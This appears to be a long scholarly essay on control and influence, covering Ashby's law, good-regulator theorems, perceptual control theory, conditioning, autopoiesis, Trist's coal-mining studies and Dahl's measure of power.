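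Managers amplify their variety by adding staff, equipment or training. More people answering the telephones, for example, can give more different answers at once. Delegation goes further, because it lets other controllers choose the responses. Suppose each complaint to a firm raises three separate questions, and each question can take four forms, making 64 combinations. Under Ashby's assumptions, a manager with four standard replies would leave at least 16 outcomes. Three clerks who each handle one question, with four replies apiece, have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combined responses and could settle every complaint. This works because the questions are separate. If the right answer about delivery depended on the answer about billing, the clerks would have to talk to each other, which would take up some of their capacity. Ashby similarly thought that a team of *n* people might have *n* times one person's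 capacity, but only if it was organised efficiently.

The law still holds in these cases, because the clerks supply the variety that the manager lacks. Ashby concluded from this that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". That is a fair measure of how much choosing one man can do, but it seems to understate what he can bring about, because officials who share his aims, or fear him, will make thousands of choices he would have approved of without his hearing about them. Delegation extends a controller's power as long as the delegates pursue the controller's goal.

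### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a regulator has. Fourteen years after publishing it, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant asked what a regulator has to be like inside. They gave their answer in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They hoped to show that making a model is necessary rather than optional, and to give neuroscience a theoretical basis.

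Conant and Ashby assume that the controlled system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator is a set of probabilities for choosing each response in each state. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these always responds to a given state in the same way.

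To see why, suppose that on some kind of night, one of the best regulators for the office heater sometimes chooses a response that leads to 19°C and sometimes one that leads to 22°C. Shifting a little probability towards whichever of these temperatures is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. In each state, then, every response that one of the best regulators uses must lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of these responses and discard the others without changing any outcome, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state.

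This theorem is sound, but it is much weaker than the title's claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that it covers only some good regulators, a point John Baez and John Wentworth had already made in blog posts. Suppose the office has two identical heaters and the controller tosses a coin to decide which to use on cold nights. The temperatures are as good as before, but the state no longer determines the response. Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex".

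The word "model" also has a very weak meaning here. The rule "turn the heater on if the loss is 3 degrees or more" counts as a model, although it predicts nothing and only sorts six kinds of night into two groups. If the best policy is to do the same thing in every state, a regulator that ignores the system is a model of it. "Good" has a similarly weak meaning, because a heater that holds the room at 35°C every day produces outcomes with zero entropy and so scores perfectly unless the definition also includes a target.

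### Copying the disturbance

Conant and Ashby considered feedback from errors a primitive and inferior way to regulate. They described a cow whose brain responds to a drop in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat. This mechanism acts only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin do better because they detect cold air directly, so when an icy draught blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first.

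Feedback can eliminate some errors completely in the long run. In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which specifies what a controller needs in order to do this. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly rejects a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of the process that generates them.

The reason is clearest when the error reaches zero. There is then no error for the controller to correct, but the disturbance remains, so the controller must generate the cancelling action itself. The running total of errors, which removed the last of the chill from the draughty room, does this. When the error is zero, the total stays constant, as does the heat lost through the window.

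The controller needs a different copy for each kind of disturbance. Suppose the heat lost through the window grows by 0.1 degrees every period. The controller adds a tenth of the running total, so the total must grow by 1 each period to keep up, which happens only if the room stays 1 degree too cold. A suitably weighted second total, which accumulates the first, removes this error. Sunshine that warms the office in a regular daily wave would require an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. In each case the controller needs to model only the disturbance, not the building.

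The classical theorem applies only when the controlled system and the source of the disturbances are both linear, with characteristics that do not change over time. The controller must also still succeed if the controlled system differs slightly from what the designer assumed. Researchers have extended the principle to many nonlinear systems under further conditions, but Ruffini notes that no equally general theorem exists for them.

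### The regulator theorems of 2025

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by redefining what it means to have a model. They consider an agent and an environment that both change deterministically in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, and the agent counts as a good regulator if the pair can start in the good set and stay in it forever.

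Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. A thermostat switches the heating off when it reads 20°C, switches it on when it reads 18°C and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting at 18°C with the heating on, the system repeats a cycle: on at 18, on at 19, off at 20, off at 19, and back to on at 18. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 or 20°C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 18 or 19°C and heats it will expect 19 or 20°C next, and will conclude from a reading of 20°C that it is at 20°C. The thermostat then switches to "off", a belief that includes 20°C but is less precise than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting.

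Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute such beliefs to a good regulator, and that these beliefs always imply that the goal is being met. The proof does not assume that the agent sees the whole environment, but extending it to systems with random behaviour is not straightforward. The result applies even to a doorstop. Unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue, a doorstop's single "belief", that the door is where it should be, never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, and they do not conclude that a designer must start by building a model. Because the theorem holds for every successful regulator, it cannot be used to find out whether a particular controller represents its surroundings in any interesting way.

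Ruffini uses a different idea of a model, based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, and compares the complexity of the world's output when the regulator is on and when it is off. The difference, Δ, measures how much the regulator simplifies the output. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes it possible to describe the world's program in fewer bits, and *M* is the number of bits saved.

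Ruffini starts by assuming that shorter programs are more probable, with the probability halving for each extra bit. He then proves that the probability of any pair of world and regulator, given what happened, is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). If a regulator simplifies the output by 20 bits (Δ) but shares only 5 bits with the world (*M*), that factor is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Successful regulation is therefore evidence of shared structure but does not guarantee it. The theorem does not require a linear system or known probabilities for the disturbances. But it is hard to apply in practice, because no algorithm can compute the complexity of every record (compression programs give only upper limits) and the constant depends on the choice of computer.

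Virgo and colleagues relate their work to *General agents need world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a more demanding idea of success. It considers agents that can fully observe their environment and achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals in it. Such an agent's choices must encode a predictive model of the environment, which someone else could in principle extract. This is closer to what most people mean by a model, and it seems right that only a wide range of goals should require one, since the thermostat has one goal and needs only two states.

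### What a bit of information can buy

None of these results measures how much a controller gains from looking before it acts. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a limit on this gain. Let *X* be the state of the system and *C* the controller's action. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound is

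Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy under feedback control. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction the available actions can achieve without observation. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore increase the achievable reduction by at most one bit.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that is in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and neither action reduces it unless the controller observes the state. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits. The system then ends in state 0 nine times out of ten, and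 the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the bound is still met exactly.

If the controller also has a reset button that sends both states to 0, it needs no information. The first term on the right side of the bound covers this case, much as the buffering term does in Ashby's law. Some systems are harder to control than the simple switch because every available action increases uncertainty. In a chaotic system where small uncertainties double at each step, a controller must learn at least one bit per step to keep the state within a fixed range. One bit is enough to tell which half of the range the state is in.

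The original bound covers a single action after a single observation. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes analogous results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. It also describes limits on how well a cell can control fluctuations in its molecules given the number of signalling events. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions. The extension matters because low entropy is necessary for control but does not ensure that the system is in the right state. If a controller meant to flip every 1 flipped every 0 instead, it would reduce the entropy just as much but leave the system in the wrong state every time.

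## What changes when the thing controlled has goals of its own?

The rooms, engines and ships considered so far have no goals. They lose heat or drift off course, but they don't respond to a push by pushing harder. A dog, an employee or an AI agent may do so, because each is a controller as well as something others want to control.

William T. Powers began working on this problem in 1953. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) set out perceptual control theory, which holds that an organism acts to keep its perceptions at reference values of its own.

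### Controlling what one senses

In an outline he wrote for *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (Powers, von Glasersfeld and Maturana, 1988), Powers argued that control systems vary their actions to control what they sense. A driver on a windy road, for example, keeps turning the steering wheel so that the car stays in its lane. The driver controls the view through the windscreen and has no preference about the position of the wheel. If the driver held the wheel at one angle, the car would soon leave the road. An observer who recorded only the wheel would see it follow the gusts and might conclude, contrary to Powers, that the wind controls the driver.

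The same reversal applies inside the body. The Psychologist gives the example of a sugary meal. On Powers's theory, the meal disturbs the blood glucose level, which the body was already controlling, though it seems natural to call the meal a stimulus and the body's adjustment a response.

Powers arranged these loops in a hierarchy, like the ship's compass loop that sets a target for the rudder loop. At the bottom he put 600 to 800 loops that each control the sensed strain in one tendon. The loops above act only by setting reference values for those below. He proposed about eleven kinds of perception, from the intensity of a sensation up to whole systems such as a self or a society. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) points out that mainstream control engineering more often works with a single loop and concentrates on its output. Engineered loops also usually get their reference values from outside,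 as when a user sets a thermostat's temperature. By contrast, *Ensoul* (2023) claims that a natural control system can always modify its own reference. "Always" seems too strong, since nobody can simply decide to have a body temperature of 35°C, but the claim fits most of what people and animals visibly do.

The lower levels of the hierarchy are close to ordinary physiology, but the upper ones are largely conjecture, and Powers admitted that he was no brain researcher. Even when a feedback loop *could* produce some behaviour, the animal might be predicting disturbances instead. Powers thought prediction could never replace feedback, which is nearly the opposite of Conant and Ashby's view that correcting errors is a primitive way to regulate. Lindsay (1974), reviewing the book in *Science*, accepted that the model differed in kind from stimulus-response models but thought Powers exaggerated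 how universal such models were. Someone who wants to control an organism doesn't need to settle most of these questions, because it is enough that organisms hold some of their perceptions steady against interference, which is hard to doubt.

### Finding out what a system controls

Nobody can see a reference value by looking at an animal. Powers proposed a test in a 1973 article, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). The experimenter guesses which variable the animal is controlling and uses physics to work out how far a small disturbance would move that variable if the animal did nothing. If the variable moves much less than that, the guess is probably right.

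Powers imagines a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees. The soldier's arm moves only 1 degree, so the muscles must have cancelled nearly all of the push. The prediction has to allow for ordinary stiffness, because otherwise a board nailed to a wall would also count as a control system. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) excludes the board by requiring a control system to use a source of energy to actively maintain its variable.

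A guess about what a system is controlling fails the test if the system doesn't resist changes to that variable. Suppose a rat presses a lever that closes an electrical circuit and delivers food. If the experimenter disconnects the circuit and works the food dispenser some other way, the rat does nothing to restore the current, so it isn't controlling the current. If the experimenter uses a harness to hold the rat back as it heads for the lever, it pushes forward at once, so its progress towards the lever is evidently closer to what it is controlling.

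Now an officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways as the helicopter approaches. If the pilot changes course, the soldier's finger stays on the helicopter. So the soldier is controlling the direction of his finger relative to the helicopter, by continually changing the reference value for his arm. Why he points is explained higher in the hierarchy, perhaps by a goal of obeying orders, which would need its own test, and how he points is explained lower down, by his muscles.

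The test is less reliable when the subject understands it. Powers thought an experimenter could learn one person's goals in any detail "if cooperation continues to satisfy his higher-order goals", which is a demanding condition. A soldier who wants to seem relaxed can let his arm swing when someone pushes it. He is then controlling the impression he makes on the experimenter, who learns little about how he holds his arm when nobody is testing him.

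### Two ways to move a controller

Powers also set a strict criterion for control in an email discussion published in the newsletter *Closed Loop* (Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, 1992). If A controls B, then whenever something disturbs B, A changes its own action to prevent any significant change in B, and A determines the state in which B stays. Powers used this criterion to reject the idea that society controls thought. If he changes his mind about something, society doesn't act to change it back, and he couldn't see how society would know that he had changed it. He wrote of "any disturbance", but no real controller could meet that standard, so the criterion is better read as covering a reasonable range of disturbances, much as Shepherd's measure of control covers a well-selected set of circumstances.

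The helicopter pilot can move the soldier's arm without touching it. When the pilot flies left, the arm swings left, because the soldier is controlling the alignment of his finger with the helicopter and the pilot has disturbed it. A pilot who is simply flying past only influences the arm. If the pilot wants the arm at 45 degrees, watches it, and changes course whenever it strays, the pilot controls it by Powers's criterion, until the soldier loses interest in pointing. The soldier has little reason to resist, because his finger stays pointed at the helicopter, and he may not notice that anyone is steering him.

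The other way is to change a reference value. Powers describes a wartime gun with a good position-control system. The barrel feels set in concrete to someone who pushes down on it, yet the operator can swing it round by turning a knob between two fingers. The motor cancels the push as a disturbance, but turning the knob changes the reference position that the system maintains.

People have no such knob. As Cziko wrote in the same discussion, "Nobody outside of me can reach in and change my reference levels." An officer can still get a soldier to lower his arm by telling him to stand easy. The order works because the soldier wants to obey orders, and he now has to lower his arm to do so. An outsider therefore usually changes an organism's lower reference value by disturbing something the organism controls at a higher level. The organism then changes the lower value itself.

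The hierarchy has to end somewhere, and at the top Powers put inherited reference values for things such as blood sugar and body temperature. An outsider can't reset these values but can create an error, a gap between the value and the body's actual state, for example by withholding food. Powers thought that a lasting error makes an organism reorganise, changing its own control systems more or less at random until the error is gone, and faster when the error is large. A trainer who controls the food can therefore wait until the animal does what the trainer wants and then feed it, but has much less control over what else the animal tries first. Powers considered this very dangerous with people, who may notice who is withholding what they need and treat that person as the disturbance.

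### Two goals for one room

Suppose a person wants an office at 20°C and an agent, which might be a colleague or a piece of software, wants it at 24°C. The person has a cooler and the agent has a heater. Each pushes in proportion to its own error, with strengths *a* and *b*. If we ignore heat lost through the walls, the temperature *T* stops changing when the two efforts are equal:

*a*(*T* − 20) = *b*(24 − *T*), so *T* = (20*a* + 24*b*)/(*a* + *b*)

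| Person's strength | Agent's strength | Temperature | Effort from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22°C | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 22°C | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 22°C | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 23.6°C | 3.6 |

When the person and the agent are equally strong, the room settles at 22°C, which is neither one's target. If both push harder by the same factor, their effort increases but the temperature stays the same. If the agent is nine times as strong as the person, the room settles at 23.6°C. The person is then 3.6 degrees from their target and the agent only 0.4 degrees from its own, though both are still working equally hard.

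A visitor could easily miss the conflict. If both strengths are 10 and somebody opens a window that removes 4 units of heat, the temperature falls only to 21.8°C. By Powers's test, the room seems to have one good controller with a reference value of 22°C. In a 1960 paper, Powers and two colleagues called such a value a "virtual reference level" and described a way to demonstrate it. An experimenter puts two forefingers together and moves them while a subject follows with one finger. The experimenter then separates the hands and moves them in opposite directions. Some subjects manage, with difficulty, to follow one hand and ignore the other, but the subject's finger commonly settles at the virtual level.

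Better controllers make the conflict worse. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces a passage from the 1973 book in which Powers says that the higher the quality of the control systems, "the more violent and disabling" the result. Integral action, which removed the lasting error in the draughty room, shows why. At 22°C both sides have an error that never goes away, so both running totals keep growing and both machines work harder. If the cooler can supply at most 10 units of effort and the heater 15, the deadlock lasts until the cooler reaches its limit. The room then warms to 24°C with the cooler at full power, so the person loses the conflict and gets no benefit from the electricity the cooler uses.

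The person could win this conflict with more force, but the agent would be left with a permanent error and a reason to look for another heater. An easier approach is to ask why the agent wants 24°C. If it is looking after seedlings on one windowsill, a heated tray would satisfy it and leave the rest of the room at 20°C. Either side could also be less exacting. If each accepted any temperature within 2 degrees of its target, both could switch off at 22°C. In his 1988 outline, Powers similarly recommended that people who have to live together tolerate error and be "a little less skillful".

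### Skinner, the pigeon and Twin Oaks

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that the environment controls behaviour through its consequences. In operant conditioning, an experimenter rewards a pigeon for doing something close to what the experimenter wants, and the pigeon then does it more often. Skinner also saw that the influence runs both ways. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, as the psychologist Rick Marken summarised it in *Closed Loop*, the pigeon's behaviour controls how the experimenter controls the pigeon, which Skinner called "reciprocal control".

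Marken called the idea of reciprocal control "a crazy notion". When he lifts a glass, he decides where it goes, and if the glass also tried to control its position, the two would be in conflict. But he allowed an exception for two systems that control different variables, such as an experimenter who controls how fast a pigeon pecks while the pigeon controls how much food it gets. Skinner was describing exactly this case. Turchin and colleagues would accept it too, since they count mutual control as two separate one-way relations. Skinner was right that both parties control something, but calling the relation reciprocal obscures the difference in their goals, which matters once the experimenter requires more pecks than the pigeon can manage.

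Powers tried to measure how much such experiments reveal about the animal. He reanalysed a study by Verhave in which rats had to press a lever a set number of times before a timer ran out, or receive a shock. One rat that had to make 8 presses averaged about 71 a minute when the timer allowed 15 seconds, and 5.4 a minute when it allowed 5 minutes. Powers assumed that the rat was keeping the probability of a shock close to zero, and fitted two constants to its results. The same constants predicted the pressing of a second rat, which had to make only 1 press, with a typical error of less than one press a minute. In his model, making a rat about 14 times as sensitive to shocks changed its rate of pressing by only 37 per cent, so the results depended mostly on the apparatus. The analysis covers only two rats, and Powers had to assume how the intervals between presses varied, but it shows how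 an experimenter can use the timer to set a rat's pressing rate while the rat controls its risk of a shock.

Behaviourists disputed that they had missed anything. William Baum replied in *Science* that they had long treated behaviour and its consequences as a feedback system, and that Powers had reinvented Skinner's "operant", a class of actions that have the same effect. Hayne Reese pointed out that many experiments had conditioned people, some of whom didn't know they were in an experiment. Powers answered that he accepted conditioning as a fact and doubted only that people could deliberately use it to control one another for long. To do so, the controller must be the sole source of something the subject wants, and a subject who notices the arrangement can try to undo it.

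Reese's unsuspecting subjects fit this answer fairly well, since people don't undo an arrangement they haven't noticed. But Powers went too far when he said that control by reward had failed throughout recorded history, since most people work for wages. Marken himself described his job as a satisfactory exchange in which he got somewhat less money than he wanted and his employer probably got somewhat less work. He expected conflict if the employer were the only one in town and insisted on a way of working he disliked.

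Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community whose planners arrange rewards so skilfully that nobody needs punishing. In 1967 a group founded Twin Oaks, near Louisa in Virginia, on the book's principles. Powers believed that the real attempt had involved "lots of coercion", and Marken found the fictional version more frightening than some dictatorships, because its good intentions masked the coercion. Another contributor, Tom Bourbon, corrected them. He had corresponded with a resident of Twin Oaks until 1986 and had read two books by people who lived there. According to Bourbon, the residents kept the community but dropped many of Skinner's principles within two or three years, because they decided that the novel's society was unrealistic for them and that its methods stood in the way of their higher goals. He thought the community had a "decidedly humanistic quality" by the 1980s.

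This account comes from an admirer of Powers's theory, and one community proves little about conditioning. Still, it contradicted Bourbon's own side, who had assumed that such a community must either use force or fall apart. Unlike pigeons in an experiment, the residents of Twin Oaks ran the system of rewards themselves, so they could change it.

### A horse and its rider

A riding horse weighs about half a tonne, several times as much as its rider, and can see, remember and decide where to go. The rider can't move it by force. To make the horse step sideways, the rider presses with one leg and stops as soon as it steps. The horse is controlling the pressure on its side, which it wants to keep close to zero, and the rider disturbs that pressure. With practice, the horse responds to a lighter touch, and eventually to a shift of weight that a bystander would not notice.

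By Powers's criterion, a good rider controls the horse's direction, because the rider brings the horse back when it drifts towards its stable. The rider doesn't control where the horse puts its feet, and would do it badly, because no one can choose footholds for four legs on rough ground at a canter. The horse itself supplies the variety of responses this requires, as Beer's clerks did for their manager.

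This control fails when the horse has a more urgent goal. A frightened horse will gallop away from a flapping sheet despite a hard pull on the reins, and the pain of the pull can frighten it more, which makes the feedback positive. Sometimes the failure is useful. If a horse refuses to cross a rotten bridge, the rider has lost control of its direction but is more likely to get home than someone on a motorcycle, which goes wherever its rider steers it.

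Controlling an intelligent animal therefore doesn't require being stronger than it. The rider needs a way to affect variables the horse cares about, and enough understanding of horses to know when it will stop caring about them. The rider also benefits from the horse's ignorance, because a horse that understood the arrangement as well as its rider does would have far more ways to end it.

### Can outsiders only perturb?

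Some cyberneticians concluded that nobody controls a living system from outside. Heinz von Foerster, who helped found second-order cybernetics, distinguished trivial machines from non-trivial ones. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, but a non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes as it operates, so its output also depends on its history.

Working out how a system behaves by testing it quickly becomes difficult when the system has hidden states. If a box has two buttons and two lamps, and each button always lights the same lamp, there are only 2² = 4 possible boxes, and pressing each button once identifies which one it is. If the box instead has two hidden states, and each press can change the state, then each of the four combinations of state and button has two possible lamps and two possible next states. That gives 4⁴ = 256 ways to wire the box,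 although some of them behave alike. With four hidden states there are 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. Testing the box can also change its state, so repeating a test may give a different result. A horse is non-trivial in this sense, because hurting itself at a gate can change how it later responds to that gate.

According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Niklas Luhmann* (2022), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-creation, in 1972 for the way living cells produce and organise themselves. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, make the membrane that holds those reactions in. On their view, an outside event can trigger a change in a living thing, but the thing's own structure determines what the change will be, so outsiders can disturb it but can't specify how it changes. The organism and its surroundings may still come to fit each other. *Encyclopaedia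 Autopoietica* quotes Maturana describing adaptation within a lifetime as a coupling between two changing structures.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended the idea from cells to society, which he described as a set of closed systems made of communications, each continuing through its own operations. According to Paetau's *Niklas Luhmann and Cybernetics*, he borrowed from Wiener, Ashby and von Foerster as well as from the biologists, but never called his own theory cybernetic. On this account, a parliament cannot direct the economy. It can pass a law against pollution, but the fine then becomes one more cost within the economy.

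Watson and Brezovec draw on Luhmann to argue that outsiders cannot command a social system, and they call control a collapsing "fantasy". They think political systems are more like "turbulent ecologies" than machines, because they are shaped by their history and can change suddenly. They recommend replacing control with "attunement", which means intervening in ways that make sense within the system's own logic.

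### How much of the dispute is about words?

The argument from structure doesn't rule out control. A car's structure also determines what happens when someone presses the accelerator. The foot triggers the acceleration, and the engine and its fuel produce it, yet people can control cars. Von Foerster's argument doesn't rule out control either. Someone who knows how the box is wired and what state it is in can light whichever lamp they want, provided that some sequence of presses leads there. His machines are hard to learn about, which makes controlling them difficult but not impossible.

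Chin and colleagues count shaping a system's constraints and incentives as control. They see their disagreement with Watson and Brezovec as partly one of framing, since Watson and Brezovec stress the limits on what outsiders can do, while they stress what outsiders can still do. They also object that abandoning the word "control" would make it harder to distinguish cases where someone can steer a system from those where nobody can.

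The pollution law illustrates that distinction. Suppose a filter costs a factory £80,000 a year and the fine for going without one is £50,000. The factory pays the fine, as Luhmann would expect. The government measures the river, finds it no cleaner and raises the fine to £100,000, so the factory fits the filter. Later the price of filters rises to £120,000, so the government raises the fine again and the river stays clean. Nobody commanded the factory in Luhmann's sense, because it based each decision on its own costs. But the government counteracted a disturbance and determined the state of the river, so by Powers's criterion it controlled the pollution. To this extent, the two sides can agree on what happened and differ only over what to call it.

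Their disagreement would go beyond wording if they were predicting what happens next. The factory might falsify its readings, move abroad or pay for a campaign against the law. Watson and Brezovec's picture of systems that change suddenly implies that the government will repeatedly fail to handle such surprises, while Chin and colleagues' picture implies that a capable government will often keep up. Neither can be right about every system, and the only way to decide is to check how often the controller fails to counteract disturbances in particular cases.

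Powers's account of purpose also conflicts with Maturana and Varela's, and rewording them would not remove the conflict. Powers's disturbance and opposing action look much like the "perturbation-compensation" that *Social systems* attributes to Maturana and Varela, and Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979), in *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, used Powers's model to support a constructivist account of knowledge. But Powers thought that a purpose is a real signal inside the organism, which an experimenter can discover by testing, while Maturana and Varela thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of the organism. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, similarly warn against reading Ashby's whole framework into autopoiesis because the two share a few terms. If Powers is right, a would-be controller can hope to find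 out what an organism wants and work with it, whereas on Maturana and Varela's view the controller has only a useful way of describing what the organism has done so far.

The denial seems correct about command but mistaken about control. Outsiders can rarely write a goal directly into a living system, and an order has no effect on someone who has no wish to obey it. But outsiders can often get and keep a particular result, as the rider does, by acting on things the system already cares about. This control depends on the system's other goals, so whoever has it should expect to lose it when those goals change.

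It is less clear whether the denial was meant to cover machines. Sceptics about machine consciousness sometimes argue that AI systems are not autopoietic, since they don't build or maintain themselves. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Eric Schwitzgebel replies that engineers could design an autopoietic one, and he describes a minimal example. If self-production were what prevented command, an ordinary AI system could be commanded while Schwitzgebel's could not. But the difficulties with the soldier, the pigeon and the horse arose because they had goals and a history, and a system can have both without making any of its own parts.

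## Who can influence whose behaviour?

People exert much of their influence over one another through machines, job descriptions and rules. The socio-technical account grew out of one such case. In the late 1940s, Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was bringing in more machinery, but productivity was not keeping pace. Miners were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, tried to explain why in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951).

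### Two ways to run a coal face

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners organised their own work and took responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. The longwall method used machinery on a much longer coal face. Managers divided the cycle among three shifts, one to get the coal and two to prepare the face and move the equipment, and gave each man a single task. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that coordination passed to supervisors, who became coercive.

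Each shift now depended on men it hardly met, and bad preparation on one shift spoiled the work of the next. Trist and Bamforth found that miners blamed the other shifts, looked out for themselves and stayed away from work to recover from it. A supervisor could order a man to do his task but could not replace the many small adjustments the old groups had made among themselves. Ashby's law suggests this is because conditions underground vary, and one supervisor has far fewer possible responses than a group whose members can each do several jobs.

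Bamforth had also seen an alternative at his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In the Haighmoor seam, better roof control allowed shorter faces, and the men proposed their own way of staffing them. Groups swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Output was high, accidents were infrequent and few men stayed away. These faces were more mechanised than the old hand-worked ones, so machinery alone could not explain the trouble elsewhere.

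Trist concluded that people and equipment form one system, and that output and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit together. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, assuming that better pay or "human relations" could make up for any harm to the workers. If fit matters, designing the technology first is a mistake, because the choice of machinery will already have determined most of what the workers do before anyone considers them.

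A later study in Durham came closer to a test by comparing two coal faces with the same equipment and conditions. On one, groups of 40 to 50 men ran the ordinary three-shift longwall cycle themselves, while the other was run conventionally. The self-managing face produced 25 per cent more at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. But the men there had also worked out a new pay system that they considered fair, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of self-management from that of the pay system.

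The National Coal Board neither disputed the results nor acted on them. Its regional board had already stopped the Haighmoor research because, Trist says, it feared that more autonomous groups would shift the balance of power. Weavers at one mill in Ahmedabad, India, also took up group working, with great success. A union leader later told Trist that other mills had not copied it because the owners did not want to share power. The way people organise work determines who can give orders to whom, and those who give the orders may prefer to keep that position even if output is lower.

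Miners' groups kept some of their autonomy for decades. According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, it survived new payment systems and new machines, and ended only when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see the work. Until then, managers could give orders but could not check most of what the miners did in response.

### Putting a number on influence

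Trist's study describes influence without measuring it. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a measure. If B does a job with probability 0.8 when A orders it and 0.3 when A does not, then A's power over B in this matter is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl explains the subtraction by imagining that he stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so his power over them is zero. A policeman who diverts the same traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl also imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99 per cent, which gives Dahl a power of 0.98 over Jones.

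Dahl's measure of power can be negative. If a son would stay at home and mow the lawn unasked, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow it, the father's power over him is −1. The father's intentions do not affect the result. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably here, but accepts that other purposes require distinctions. The distinction between influence and feedback control is one of these.

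The calculation does not depend on what A does after giving the order. A can send B a letter, leave the country and never learn what happened, and A's power is still 0.5. A does not sense the result, compare it with a reference value or correct it, so A influences B without feedback control. Now suppose that A checks in the evening and, if B has not done the job, repeats the order once. If the second order works as well as the first, the chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and this feedback raises A's power from 0.5 to 0.66.

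Good feedback can also hide a controller's influence. Suppose a regional manager phones a shop only on days when it is falling behind, and each call brings in extra staff. The shop meets its sales target on 95 per cent of the days when she calls and 95 per cent of the days when she doesn't. Dahl's formula, applied to these records, would put her power at zero. But without her calls the shop might meet its target on only 20 per cent of the bad days, and comparing bad days with and without a call would put her power at 0.75. Controllers act when something has gone wrong, so any measure of their influence has to take the disturbances into account.

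Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, comparing their votes with the Senate's decisions. A senator who always guessed the majority's position and voted with it would come out near the top, even though the Senate was influencing him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. To solve it, a researcher needs to know what each senator did before the vote, and such records rarely exist.

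There is also no single scale for comparing one person's power with another's. Dahl could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no way to decide who had more power, because the two cases involved different people and different responses.

### Agendas and wants

Dahl's critics thought he had looked for power mainly in open decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in the 1960s that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added that the most effective power may shape what people want, so that they never think of objecting. In the cold office, the landlord can refuse a request for more heat. He can also keep heating off the agenda of the tenants' meeting, or encourage a culture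 in which newcomers learn that only weak people complain of the cold.

Lukes's point affects how one should use Dahl's numbers. Suppose that years of such encouragement have made the staff 80 per cent likely to accept a cold room whether or not anyone orders them to. By Dahl's measure, the power of an order is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, although the landlord gets his way more easily than before.

The formula can cover this case if we count the years of encouragement, rather than the order, as the landlord's action. If staff without that experience would accept the cold with probability 0.3, his power is again 0.5. This is in line with *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015), which argues that Dahl's general concept implies nothing about what B prefers and allows for indirect and long-term power, and that the critics confused this concept with the methods Dahl used in particular studies.

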